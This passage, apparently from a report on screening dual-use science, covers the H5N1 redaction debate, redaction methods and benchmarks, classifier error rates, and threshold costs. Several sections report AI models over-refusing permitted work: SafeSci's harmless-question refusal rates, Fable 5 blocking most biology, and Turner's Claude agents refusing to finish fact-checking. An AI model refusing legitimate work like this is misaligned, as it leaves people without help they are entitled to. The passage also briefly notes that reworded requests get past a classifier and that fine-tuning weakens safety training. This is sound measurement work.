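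The same details could help laboratories that monitor wild flu viruses for dangerous changes. The journals therefore agreed to the cuts only if the government found a way to get the full papers to people with a legitimate need for them, and it never did. In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 participants to Geneva, where they read both the full and the redacted versions under tight security. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because public health laboratories urgently needed the information. They saw no practical way to deliver confidential details to laboratories worldwide. Some pointed out that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new.

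By then it may have been too late to restrict the papers. In *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, a news report from that month, Butler cites the biodefence expert Richard Ebright's view that there was little to gain from restricting them because many flu researchers had already seen them.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after some further changes. The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data could help surveillance, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse and that public health was unlikely to benefit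 soon.

The reversal came partly because the manuscripts had changed and the board had heard new evidence, some of it classified, but practical problems with redaction also mattered. In *One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 account, board member Ken Berns says that officials "couldn't make redaction work" because there was no good international channel for sharing the details and no agency would take on the job.

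Deciding which lines to cut was evidently not the hard part, since the board had agreed on that in December and redacted versions existed by February. The cuts failed because honest readers needed the same details, experts could fill the gaps, and copies were already in circulation. Software that marked the passages in seconds would not have solved any of these problems, though it might have helped if the authors had run it before showing the papers to anyone.

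Software would not have settled the disagreement over Fouchier's paper either, because the board's members disagreed after reading the same manuscript and hearing the same briefings. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) acknowledges that such decisions rest on "informed but subjective judgments". Besides cutting text, the report also describes delaying a paper, for example until a countermeasure is widely available, or limiting who receives it.

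### Deleting and masking

Suppose the village newsletter's editor receives this item:

> The Greens at the blue house won first prize at the village show for their roses, which they feed with banana skins. The roses need water every evening until the family returns from Spain on Sunday. The house key is under the third flowerpot.

The editor could treat the sentence about the key in four ways:

| Treatment | What readers see | What they lose |
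|---|---|---|
| Delete the document | Nothing | The prize and the gardening advice as well as the key |
| Mask words | "The house key is under the ▇▇▇ ▇▇▇." | The hiding place, though they can see that there is one |
| Rewrite more generally | "A neighbour can let helpers in." | Any way to get in without asking around |
| Replace with a false statement | "The house key is at the bakery." | The truth, and perhaps their trust in the newsletter |

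Deleting the whole document takes the least work and leaves no gap from which readers could infer what was removed. It suits large training sets, but for a journal it amounts to rejecting the paper.

Masking hides selected words and leaves the rest unchanged, so it cannot introduce a new mistake, and readers know that something is missing. However, the text around a gap can reveal what was removed. Masking also works poorly when no single word is hazardous, because readers can infer hazardous information that the passage never states. Developers can apply a similar method to individual tokens while training a language model.

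### Rewriting at a more general level

Rewriting can remove implied facts because it changes whole sentences. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe the largest published example in *Safety Pretraining*. They rewrote harmful web pages so that a language model could learn from them safely. The pages mostly contained toxic or abusive material rather than hazardous science, but the method could apply to both.

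The team started with a large collection of educational web pages. Two classifiers scored each page for harm from 0 to 5, and the team used the higher of the two scores, because it preferred false alarms to misses. Pages that scored 0 needed no change. For pages with scores of 1 to 3, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote new versions under three main instructions:

1. Put a warning or some context before any sensitive idea.
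2. Explain why the material is sensitive and how readers might misunderstand it.
3. Word each sentence so that it is safe even when someone reads it alone.

The team used twelve prompts to rewrite the text in formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, producing more than 100 billion tokens. They used the worst pages, those scored 4 or 5, to create short moral lessons and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They did not rely on rewriting for these pages.

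Applied to the newsletter, the method might produce "Some families leave a spare key outside when they travel. This can help burglars, so it is safer to give the key to a neighbour." The new text is sensible, but it is now about home security and no longer mentions the Greens or their roses.

The published example has a similar problem. It turns a web page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child, and the part printed in the paper gives neither the place nor the year. Maini and colleagues want rewriting to preserve the essential facts. They report that it made harmful phrases less common, and that models trained with all their safety measures did about as well on general tests as a model trained on raw text. Neither result measures how many facts a typical page lost.

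They also measured how often models complied with harmful requests. Each model first had the usual safety training and then further training on school mathematics, which is harmless material but tends to weaken the effect of safety training.

| Text the model first learned from | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |

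Deleting all the doubtful pages made the model slightly worse than no filtering, and adding the rewritten versions made it better. Maini and colleagues think that a model never trained on unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. Adding the refusals lowered the rate further, to 25.1%, and then adding the moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%.

This evidence concerns how a model behaves and may not apply to what it knows. A model can learn to be rude from almost any rude text, but it needs particular facts to explain a laboratory method. O'Brien and colleagues, who built the two-stage filter for biology, suggest that filtering works against precise knowledge but not against tendencies such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. They tested two of Maini and colleagues' models, one filtered and one unfiltered, and the results fit this idea. The filtered model was only slightly harder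 to corrupt by further training, and it was easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples.

The rule about single sentences would also need to change for scientific papers. If the hazard comes from combining several passages, a rewriter that checks one sentence at a time could approve them all.

OpenAI has applied the idea of a safe level of detail to chatbots. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier ChatGPT models were trained to either answer fully or refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. This works badly for dual-use questions, which may be safe to answer only in general terms. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about lighting fireworks, which could come from someone planning a display or someone building explosives. The new method trains models to give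 safe answers instead of judging whether users mean well. OpenAI introduced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and reports that it improved both safety and helpfulness compared with refusal-based training.

A chatbot has an easier task than a redactor in one respect, because it writes its answer from scratch and has no original to stay faithful to. *Redacted Contextual Question Answering with Generative Large Language Models* (Lichtefeld, Cecil and colleagues, 2024) tested a task between the two, in which models had to answer questions using information that included sensitive material while obeying rules about what to withhold. Most of the models struggled, although models have improved a great deal since then.

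Even a perfect rewrite in general terms omits methods that scientists need to repeat and check one another's work. The NSABB's members accepted that loss in the H5N1 case, where readers of the redacted papers would have had to take the main result on trust.

### Replacing text with false statements

Replacing a hazardous passage with false text could in theory protect more than deleting it. A model trained on wrong answers might be harder to teach the right ones later, because it would first have to unlearn the wrong ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on a larger scale after Anthropic had, by their account, made it work in a small proof of concept.

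Researchers had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write two corrupted versions of the WMDP papers on hazardous biology. The "weak" version contained errors that only an expert was meant to notice. The "strong" version changed the papers so heavily that much of the text was close to nonsense. The researchers mixed these documents into the last phase of training for models that had otherwise been trained on filtered text, then tested the models' proxy knowledge.

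Adding the corrupted papers did not convincingly improve on filtering alone. When the team later tried to teach the models the missing biology, those trained on false text seemed to learn it slightly more slowly, judging by multiple-choice questions. On other tests, the false text was more likely to raise a model's score than to lower it.

This result is strange, since false statements should not teach true ones. O'Brien and colleagues offer two speculative explanations. The first is that the corrupted papers still sounded like biology, which made the models better at spotting which answer looks right. The test does allow some guessing, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the full test, compared with 25% for random choice. The team had removed questions that models could answer from the answer choices alone, but other clues may have remained. The second explanation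 is that Claude corrupted each paper separately, so the errors did not agree with one another. A model trained on contradictory errors may not learn any of them. A consistent set of false papers might work better, but someone would have to plan it as a whole.

In a related experiment, the team trained Maini and colleagues' models on answers that complied incompetently with harmful requests. This also largely failed to stop attempts to get harmful answers out of the models.

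In *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk*, Campbell, Herington and White (2023) had already proposed corrupting numerical data, by adding random errors only to the sensitive part of a chemical dataset. Scientists could then share the dataset, and a model trained on it would predict well for ordinary chemicals and badly for dangerous ones. The team tested this on a simple curve, a small neural network with artificial data, and a network that predicts a property of molecules. The errors worsened predictions mainly for the sensitive data. Leaving that data out often worked well enough too, but the researchers then couldn't control how wrong the predictions would be, since a model can sometimes extrapolate into the gap.

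Replacing hazardous passages with false text seems defensible only in training data, because no person is supposed to rely on that data. In a journal, the false text would corrupt the scientific record, and honest scientists would waste months on experiments that could not work. Telling readers that some details are false would prevent this, but it would also give them reason to doubt every number in the paper.

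### Counting facts before and after

Comparing these options requires measuring both what a redaction removes and what it leaves. Word counts are a poor measure, because a rewrite can change every word without removing any facts. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) instead counts *propositions*, which are minimal pieces of information that a reader can infer from a text, whether or not the text states them.

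The benchmark contains 514 texts and 187 policies, each of which describes a kind of information to keep secret, from teachers' names to business strategy. A language model drafted a list of propositions for each text and marked those that broke a policy, and two people reviewed and corrected its work. This produced 8,053 propositions. In a test, a model receives a text and its policy and returns a redacted version. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then checks whether each proposition can still be inferred. The two scores are

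security = sensitive propositions removed ÷ all sensitive propositions

utility = harmless propositions kept ÷ all harmless propositions

Jeon and colleagues write security as TN ÷ (TN + FP) and utility as TP ÷ (TP + FN). They count a proposition as "positive" if it survives redaction, so a true negative (TN) is a sensitive fact that was removed, a false positive (FP) is a sensitive fact that remains, a true positive (TP) is a harmless fact that remains, and a false negative (FN) is a harmless fact that was removed. Security is therefore recall for sensitive facts, and utility is 100% minus the false positive rate in the usual sense, which is the share of harmless facts removed.

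To see how the scores work, take the item about the Greens and a policy against helping burglars. Suppose that one program masks a few words in the second and third sentences:

> The roses need water every evening while the family is in ▇▇▇ until ▇▇▇. The house key is under the ▇▇▇ ▇▇▇.

Another program rewrites the entire item:

> The Greens won first prize at the village show for their roses. They use a home-made feed and plenty of water.

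The original contains five harmless propositions and four sensitive ones:

| Proposition | Type | After masking | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Greens won first prize for their roses | Harmless | Kept | Kept |
| The prize was at the village show | Harmless | Kept | Kept |
| The Greens live at the blue house | Harmless | Kept | Removed |
| They feed the roses with banana skins | Harmless | Kept | Removed |
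| The roses need water every evening | Harmless | Kept | Removed |
| The family is away | Sensitive | Kept | Removed |
| The family will be away until Sunday | Sensitive | Removed | Removed |
| A house key is hidden under something | Sensitive | Kept | Removed |
| The key is under the third flowerpot | Sensitive | Removed | Removed |

Masking removes two of the four sensitive propositions and keeps all five harmless ones, so its security is 2 ÷ 4 = 50% and its utility is 5 ÷ 5 = 100%. Rewriting removes all four sensitive propositions but keeps only two of the harmless ones, so its security is 4 ÷ 4 = 100% and its utility is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. A gardener would probably prefer the masked version, because the phrase "a home-made feed" in the rewritten version is too vague to help them grow better roses.

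A careful editor could get 100% on both scores by ending the text after "The roses need water every evening", because the item's dangerous facts are in separate clauses from the harmless ones. Few texts separate the two this cleanly.

### What the models scored

Jeon and colleagues tested eleven models with three methods. One was masking, and the others were a rewrite and a second rewrite of the result. These are some of the scores:

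| Model and method | Security | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, masking | 38.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5, one rewrite | 72.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5, two rewrites | 77.1% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite | 59.5% | 68.6% |

With GPT-5, rewriting removed almost twice as many sensitive facts as masking did, but it also removed more than half of the harmless ones. The highest security score in the test was 80.9%, with a utility score of 37.6%. Claude Sonnet 4 had one of the better balances between security and utility, though the differences between models were modest.

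Masking did about equally badly with every model, with security scores from 36% to 52%, and one of the smallest models scored highest. Better models are therefore unlikely to make masking effective, at least in the keyword-based form that the team tested. Rewriting, however, improved with stronger models and with repetition. GPT-4.1-mini with seven rewrites slightly outperformed GPT-5 with two. All eleven models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

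Even the top score would be worrying for a serious hazard. If a paper contains five sensitive facts, and a program removes each with a probability of 80.9%, independently of the others, it would remove all five only about 35% of the time (0.809⁵). An average over thousands of propositions is suitable for comparing methods, but an editor needs to know whether a particular paper still contains anything dangerous.

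In one smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-nano received each text in pieces, in order, and had to redact each piece before it saw the next. Its security fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because some facts are sensitive only when read with a later passage. A program that splits a long paper into chunks could have the same problem.

In another check, 150 of the 4,460 propositions in GPT-4.1's rewrites (3.36%) were not supported by the original. Some of these may be harmless, such as a made-up name in place of a real one. In a scientific paper, though, a wrong figure or an invented result could mislead readers for years, and the author would have to check the rewrite line by line.

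Rewrites can also look better than they are. A language-model judge scored GPT-4.1's redactions for how well they preserved the overall meaning and how well they read:

| GPT-4.1 method | Harmless facts kept | Similarity of meaning | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 82.0% | 77.5 | 89.1 |
| One rewrite | 55.1% | 80.2 | 94.8 |

The judge considered the rewrite closer in meaning to the original, even though it had lost far more facts. An editor skimming a smooth rewrite could easily make the same mistake, because no black bars show where facts are missing.

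The measurements depend on how well GPT-4.1-mini can tell whether a fact can still be inferred. It missed 1.45% of the propositions in the original texts and wrongly found 2.62% in texts that no longer contained the evidence. Both error rates are low, but GPT-4.1-mini may have missed more in the redacted texts, because facts that are only hinted at are harder to detect.

### How far people agree

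*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company A10 Networks, tests the narrower task of masking personal information in 200 documents from 11 fields, including medicine, law and finance. It separates *mandatory* items, such as passwords, which nobody should ever share, from *contextual* ones, where the decision to mask depends on who will read the document and why.

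The benchmark's *R-Score* gives partial credit for hiding part of an item:

R-Score = mandatory items covered ÷ (number of mandatory items + penalties)

Hiding harmless text or only part of a contextual item adds a penalty. Hiding a contextual item completely adds no penalty, and leaving it alone normally adds none either. Suppose a newsletter prints two alarm codes by mistake, and a program hides all of one, half of the other, and one harmless word in the middle of a sentence. The coverage is 1 + 0.5, the penalty is 1, and the score is 1.5 ÷ (2 + 1) = 0.5.

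Brynjólfsson and colleagues also had 85 people redact parts of the documents:

| Type of text | What the participants did |
|---|---|
| Mandatory items | Hid 89.4% |
| Contextual items | Hid 47.7% |
| Safe text | Left 94.1% alone |

Krippendorff's alpha over all these decisions was 0.540, too low for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement came from the contextual items, on which two participants were 1.8 times as likely to disagree as on mandatory ones. Some participants hid nearly every contextual item and others hid hardly any, so different rules seem to explain the disagreement more than carelessness does.

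The best AI models scored an average of 0.71 on all 200 documents. On the 48 documents that people had also worked on, the models scored 0.81 and the participants' majority decisions scored 0.77. These models worked best when the researchers presented the task as editing a file. The best of the small models built for hiding personal information scored 0.58.

Outperforming people at this task means less than it might seem, because the R-Score doesn't favor either rule for contextual items. A model can score well by handling the clear cases neatly and applying either rule to the rest. In dual-use research, the clear cases are probably few. Fouchier's paper was a contextual item on which specialists split 12 to 6, and one side or the other would have had to write a program's instructions.

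### From emails to hazardous science

RedacBench contains 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 36 student essays. RedactionBench draws mostly on public forms and reports, with invented personal details added. Neither benchmark contains hazardous science, so several aspects of their results may not carry over to it.

The secrets in these texts are mostly facts about particular people, companies and plans. If a program removes the date of a land sale from an email, a stranger can't work it out from general principles. Science is more predictable, so specialists may be able to fill the gaps, as they could have with the H5N1 papers. RedacBench counts facts that a reader could infer, but it uses a small general-purpose model as the reader and gives it only one text. A biologist with a library would recover more, so scores measured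 this way would probably overstate the security of a redacted scientific paper.

Document length could also affect redaction. The longest documents in RedactionBench are 10 pages, while a paper with its supplementary files may be much longer and may repeat the same detail in a table, a caption and the methods section. If redaction misses one of those copies, the detail remains available. Jeon and colleagues warn against using fully automatic redaction without rigorous human oversight in high-stakes fields, referring to medicine, law and finance.

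The largest difference may be that RedacBench's scores ignore how useful sensitive facts can be. The benchmark classifies every proposition as sensitive or harmless and counts only the harmless ones towards utility, so removing a sensitive fact never lowers the utility score. This is reasonable for a password, which no outside reader needs, but the withheld details of the H5N1 papers were also the part that flu laboratories wanted. A redaction that removed all of those details and kept everything else would have scored 100% for both security and utility, and the participants in Geneva would still have rejected it. A benchmark for dual-use papers would need a third score for the value of the sensitive facts to honest readers, and someone would have to decide how useful each fact is.

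## Measuring missed hazards and over-flagging

Redaction benchmarks use texts chosen because they contain something to remove, but most of the papers that screening software processes are harmless. Because hazards are rare, most flags are wrong even when the classifier is good, and missed hazards are hard to count.

### How rarity lowers precision

Suppose a preprint server holds 50,000 papers, of which 250 (0.5%) are hazardous. Its classifier has a recall of 90%, so it catches 225 of the hazardous papers and misses 25. It also has a false positive rate of 10%, so it flags 4,975 of the 49,750 harmless papers. Only 225 of the 5,200 flagged papers are hazardous, a precision of about 4%. If an expert needs an hour for each flagged paper, checking them all takes almost three working years.

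A lower false positive rate helps a great deal, provided that recall stays at 90%:

| False positive rate | Hazardous papers caught | Harmless papers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 | 4,975 | 4.3% |
| 1% | 225 | 498 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 225 | 50 | 82% |

Better recall hardly changes precision. A classifier that caught all 250 hazardous papers at a false positive rate of 10% would still have a precision of only 4.8%. The general formula is

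precision = hR ÷ (hR + (1 − h)F)

where h is the hazardous share of the collection, R is recall and F is the false positive rate. With h at 0.5% and R at 90%, F has to be below about 0.45% before most flags are right.

The 0.5% is an assumption, and nobody has measured the real share. If it were 0.1%, the original classifier's precision would fall from 4.3% to 0.9%. Precision measured on one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision on another. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better, but only between collections of similar papers.

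### Looking for misses among unflagged papers

Precision is fairly easy to measure, because someone has to read the flagged papers anyway. Experts can estimate how many of the 44,800 unflagged papers are hazardous by reading a random sample and scaling up. If 2 out of 1,000 sampled papers are hazardous, the estimate is 0.2% of 44,800, or about 90 missed papers.

A sample often contains no hazardous papers. If a share q of all unflagged papers is hazardous, the chance of finding none in a sample of 500 is (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰, which is 5% when q is about 0.6%. Finding none in 500 therefore gives 95% confidence that the share is no higher than about 0.6%. Up to about 300 of 50,000 unflagged papers could still be hazardous. The *rule of three* approximates the upper limit as 3 divided by the sample size.

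In the example, 0.6% of the 44,800 unflagged papers is about 268, so if a sample of 500 contained no hazards, recall could be anywhere from 46% to 100%. The classifier actually missed 25 papers, and a sample of 500 would include none of them about three times in four. To show with 95% confidence that it had missed no more than 25, experts would have to read about 5,000 unflagged papers without finding a hazard. That is almost as many papers as the classifier flagged, and if it had missed 25, a sample of that size would probably contain two or three of them.

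Experts can find more misses in the same time by concentrating on papers that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 4,800 papers scored just below it and 40,000 scored far below. The experts read 400 from each group and find two hazardous papers in the first group and none in the second. They read one in twelve of the first group, so they estimate that it contains about 24 hazardous papers. The estimate for the second group is zero, but the upper limit is still about 300 hazardous papers. If the classifier overlooks a whole type of hazard, papers of that type are likely to be in the second group.

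Experts' mistakes can also inflate the estimate of missed hazards. If they wrongly call 1% of harmless papers hazardous, a sample of 500 produces about five false misses, which become about 450 when the estimate is scaled up. A second expert should therefore check every apparent miss.

The control group in Sharma and colleagues' study of bioRxiv, 500 random papers without their keywords, can serve as a sample of this kind. The language-model judge's average score for these papers was 0.020, or 170 points in total with 17 scores per paper. A single score of 3 was enough for a flag, so the judge could have flagged anywhere from none of the papers to 56.

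Even if the judge flagged none of the papers it checked that lacked the keywords, it could still have flagged up to 0.6% of all 50,352 such papers, or about 300, if it had checked them all. It would have flagged an estimated 550 of the papers with the keywords. The keyword search could therefore have missed about a third of the papers that the judge would have flagged.

### Harmless papers that resemble hazardous ones

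A random sample is a poor test of over-flagging, because most harmless papers are easy to recognize as harmless. Suppose 2,000 of the 49,750 harmless papers are about infectious diseases, and the classifier flags a quarter of those and no other harmless papers. Its overall false positive rate is only about 1%, but it holds up one in four papers in the field that most needs to publish quickly during an outbreak. A random sample of 500 harmless papers would contain about 20 on infectious diseases and produce about five false alarms, too few to learn much from. A test set of 500 harmless papers on infectious diseases would produce about 125 false alarms, enough to measure the rate and see which features of the text cause the errors.

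A random sample of papers is still needed to estimate precision and workload. In this example, someone who put the 25% into the precision formula would predict more than 12,000 false alarms instead of 500.

Something similar happened with Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. In the company's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Both can be true because most people presumably used Fable for something other than biology, so biologists could learn almost nothing from the average about how often the system would block them.

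### SafeSci's harmless and hazardous questions

*SafeSci* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, March 2026) introduces a test that checks for both kinds of error. It tests how AI models respond to questions, so it does not directly measure how well a filter sorts papers, but both tasks require telling dangerous content from harmless content on the same subject. The test contains about 250,000 questions on 125 tasks in seven fields. The tasks are divided into *safety knowledge*, which a model should answer (for example, how to store a flammable material safely), and *safety risk*, which it should refuse.

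Zhu and colleagues gave 24 models five random draws of 3,000 questions each. These are some of the results:

| Model | Harmless biology questions refused | Hazardous biology questions refused | Harmless questions refused, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 87% | 42% |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning | 89% | 100% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 93% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1, non-reasoning | 15% | 93% | 9% |
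| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 75% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5% | 14% | 6% |

In biology, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused harmless questions slightly more often than hazardous ones, so its refusals were no guide to which questions were hazardous. Judged on the hazardous questions alone, it would have rated as one of the safer models. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 refused more of the hazardous questions and far fewer of the harmless ones. Developers have since replaced all these models, but the comparison shows why a refusal rate for hazardous questions means little without one for harmless questions.

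Zhu and colleagues think that models have learned to associate certain biological terms, such as the names of viruses, with refusal. But 16 of the 17 open models had their highest rate of wrong refusals in physics, where the harmless questions deal mostly with radiation and nuclear safety.

The refusal rates depend on a debatable definition of "harmless". The team assumed that a model should answer if the user could find the information on public websites or in public datasets. By Bostrom's reasoning, some public information is still hazardous. The scientists Zhu and colleagues consulted also differed considerably in how they classified particular questions. A developer may have intended some of the refusals that count as errors in this test.

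The accuracy scores also suggest that the refusal rate covers a different set of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 42% of the harmless biology questions correctly, which would be impossible if it had refused 93% of them. The accuracy test used only multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The refusal rate probably also covers tasks that require the model to write out a biological sequence, and a cautious developer might well want it to refuse some of those.

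Zhu and colleagues also built a safety training set of 1.5 million examples. After training on it, Llama 3.1 8B refused 86% of hazardous biology questions, up from 55%, but its accuracy on harmless ones fell from 75% to 42%. The researchers acknowledge that in biology the model did not learn their distinction between knowledge and risk. In chemistry, the same training raised refusals from 49% to 94% and accuracy from 46% to 79%, so greater caution does not always make a model less useful.

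### BioSafe-Guard's near-perfect scores

In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) report much better results for BioSafe-Guard, a small classifier that screens requests to design proteins. It blocks those for toxins before they reach a language model. The team, based mainly at Peking University, trained it on 300 toxin requests and 300 harmless ones. When they repeatedly trained it on four fifths of these requests and tested it on the rest, its F1 score averaged 0.992. It then missed seven of 631 new toxin requests (1.1%) and blocked three of 300 harmless ones (1.0%).

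None of the 631 test requests appeared in the training data, but the two sets are probably very similar. The team drew both from the same public protein database and used language models to turn the entries into requests. Most of the benchmark follows a single English template. In the village newsletter example, this would be like training a classifier on "Where does the family at number 12 hide its key?" and testing it on the same question about number 14. A high score would show that the classifier recognizes the template, but it might still miss a burglar who worded the question differently.

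When Quan and colleagues tested the classifier on reworded requests, it still caught 92.0% of them, but the share it missed rose from about 1% to 8%.

The team also trained a second classifier on the same 600 requests, starting from a general language model instead of one trained on biomedical papers. It blocked only 0.7% of the 300 harmless requests, slightly fewer than BioSafe-Guard. But when the team put it in front of Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini's score on a general biology exam fell from 94.0% to 55.5%, presumably because the classifier blocked about 40% of the questions. With BioSafe-Guard, the score fell only to 93.2%. The 300 harmless requests resembled the training data, and the over-flagging that made the second classifier nearly useless appeared only when the team tested it on a different kind of harmless text.

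Even if BioSafe-Guard's error rates held for scientific papers, most of its flags would be wrong. In the collection of 50,000 papers, it would catch 247 of the 250 hazardous ones and flag about 500 harmless ones, a precision of 33%. This estimate is also uncertain because it relies on only three false alarms in 300 harmless test items. The 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so precision could be from 15% to 70%. Showing that a false positive rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless test items with no false alarms.

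### Error rates of classifiers in use

AI companies run some of the largest biology filters in daily use, though these screen conversations rather than papers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives results from two sets of tests. OpenAI tested the model's responses without the separate monitor that also screens conversations. SecureBio, a non-profit research group, used BioTIER, the benchmark that sorts biological content into levels of danger, to test a version with safeguards.

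| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Internal: safe responses to severe prompts | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Internal: safe responses to dual-use prompts | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Internal: harmless prompts not wrongly refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| BioTIER: refused, of requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| BioTIER: allowed, of harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

In both tests, the newer model stopped more hazardous requests but also refused more harmless ones. The tests differ widely on how much it misses. In OpenAI's test, Astra gave an unsafe response to 0.2% of severe prompts, while in SecureBio's, 17.1% of the requests it should have refused got through. The tests used different prompts and scoring. OpenAI counts any safe response as a success, including a harmless general answer, while BioTIER counts only blocks and responses that don't really answer the question. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6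 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, which covers the earlier model, notes that the best models refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts. A recall figure from either test needs to be quoted with a description of the test.

Rarity also matters more here than in a collection of papers. Suppose 100 in a million biology requests are hazardous. At Astra's BioTIER rates, the system would refuse 83 of them and about 47,000 harmless ones, so roughly one refusal in 570 would be justified.

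Anthropic has published less about its classifiers' errors. In August 2026, it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier on revised rules that describe harmless uses in more detail. Anthropic reports that this reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It doesn't report recall for either version, and says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research biology. Anthropic deployed Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, according to the newer model's *System Card* (2026).

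An 85% reduction in fallbacks does not determine how many of the remaining ones are mistakes. If 100 of every 1,000 original fallbacks were correct and the new classifier kept all of them, precision rose from 10% to 67%, but if only ten were correct and it kept those, precision rose from 1% to 7%. Some of the mistakes are deliberate. Anthropic describes a *safety margin* of requests that the classifier blocks as a precaution even though they are very likely harmless. Anthropic also still blocks dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, and acknowledges that Fable is therefore not yet usable for professional biology research.

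The data scientist Stephen Turner asked a group of Claude agents to check the facts and statistics in his review of biosecurity tests for AI. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, recounts that this worked well until nearly every model he tried refused to continue because of the subject. He gave up and checked the paper himself. Richter (2026), in *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization*, gave four models 73 harmless science prompts and observed some apparently mistaken refusals by Claude Opus 4.5. These reports show that over-flagging affects real work, but not how often. Turner's review also discussed ways around safeguards, so a developer might consider some of the refusals correct.

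### Choosing a threshold

To decide whether a lower threshold is worth the extra false alarms, one can compare the expected cost per document at each setting:

expected cost = h(1 − R)M + (1 − h)FA

Here h, R and F are again the hazardous share, recall and false positive rate, M is the loss from a miss, and A is the loss from a false alarm. The best threshold has the lowest expected loss.

Suppose the preprint server can choose between two settings for its 50,000 papers. The low threshold has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, and the high one has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 1%. The low threshold catches 50 more hazardous papers but raises about 4,480 more false alarms. It is the better choice if a miss is more than about 90 times as bad as a false alarm. If each false alarm takes an hour of an expert's time, the low threshold requires a little over two weeks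 of work for each additional hazardous paper it catches, which seems worthwhile if even a few of those papers could contribute to a disaster.

The same calculation applies to the change from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on BioTIER. The newer model refused 16.7 percentage points more of the requests it should refuse, and 3.7 points more of the harmless ones. If 0.5% of requests are hazardous, the change reduces expected harm as long as a miss is more than 44 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only one request in 10,000 is hazardous, a miss has to be more than 2,200 times as harmful.

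There is also a rule for single documents. If a document has a probability p of being hazardous, passing it has an expected cost of pM and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > A ÷ (A + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a filter should flag any document with more than a 1% probability of being hazardous. One can also calculate this ratio from a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues' training-data filter removed documents that scored above 0.0105, which makes sense if a miss is about 94 times as bad as a false alarm. This assumes that the score is the true probability that a document is hazardous. A classifier trained on a collection in which a third of the documents are hazardous will give scores that are too high on the web, where hazards are much rarer, unless its developers correct for this.

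The main objection to all these formulas is that nobody knows how much harm a miss would do. Most missed papers probably lead to no harm at all, but one might contribute to millions of deaths. If plausible values of M range from ten times A to a million times A, the best threshold for a single document ranges from 9% to 0.0001%. At a threshold of 0.0001%, a screener would have to flag nearly everything. Real cases do little to narrow the range. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that between December and August Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. The company said it was hard to determine what the users intended. These are also only the cases it detected.

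The harm from a false alarm is also uncertain. It takes an hour of an expert's time, but the harm is far greater if the flagged paper describes a vaccine and people die because of the delay. False alarms may also make screening worse, since reviewers who find nothing wrong in 22 out of 23 flagged papers may stop reading carefully.

This objection rules out precise answers, but the formula can still be useful. A preprint server doesn't need to know exactly how bad a miss is if it is confident that a miss is much worse than losing 90 hours of work. The calculation also makes people state a judgment that is otherwise implicit in their choice of threshold. Anthropic stated such a judgment, without numbers, when it explained that it had blocked almost all biology because misuse could be catastrophic and refining the classifier first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. People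 who cannot agree on how bad a miss is can instead set a minimum recall and choose the threshold that achieves it with the fewest false alarms, but they then need a reliable estimate of recall.

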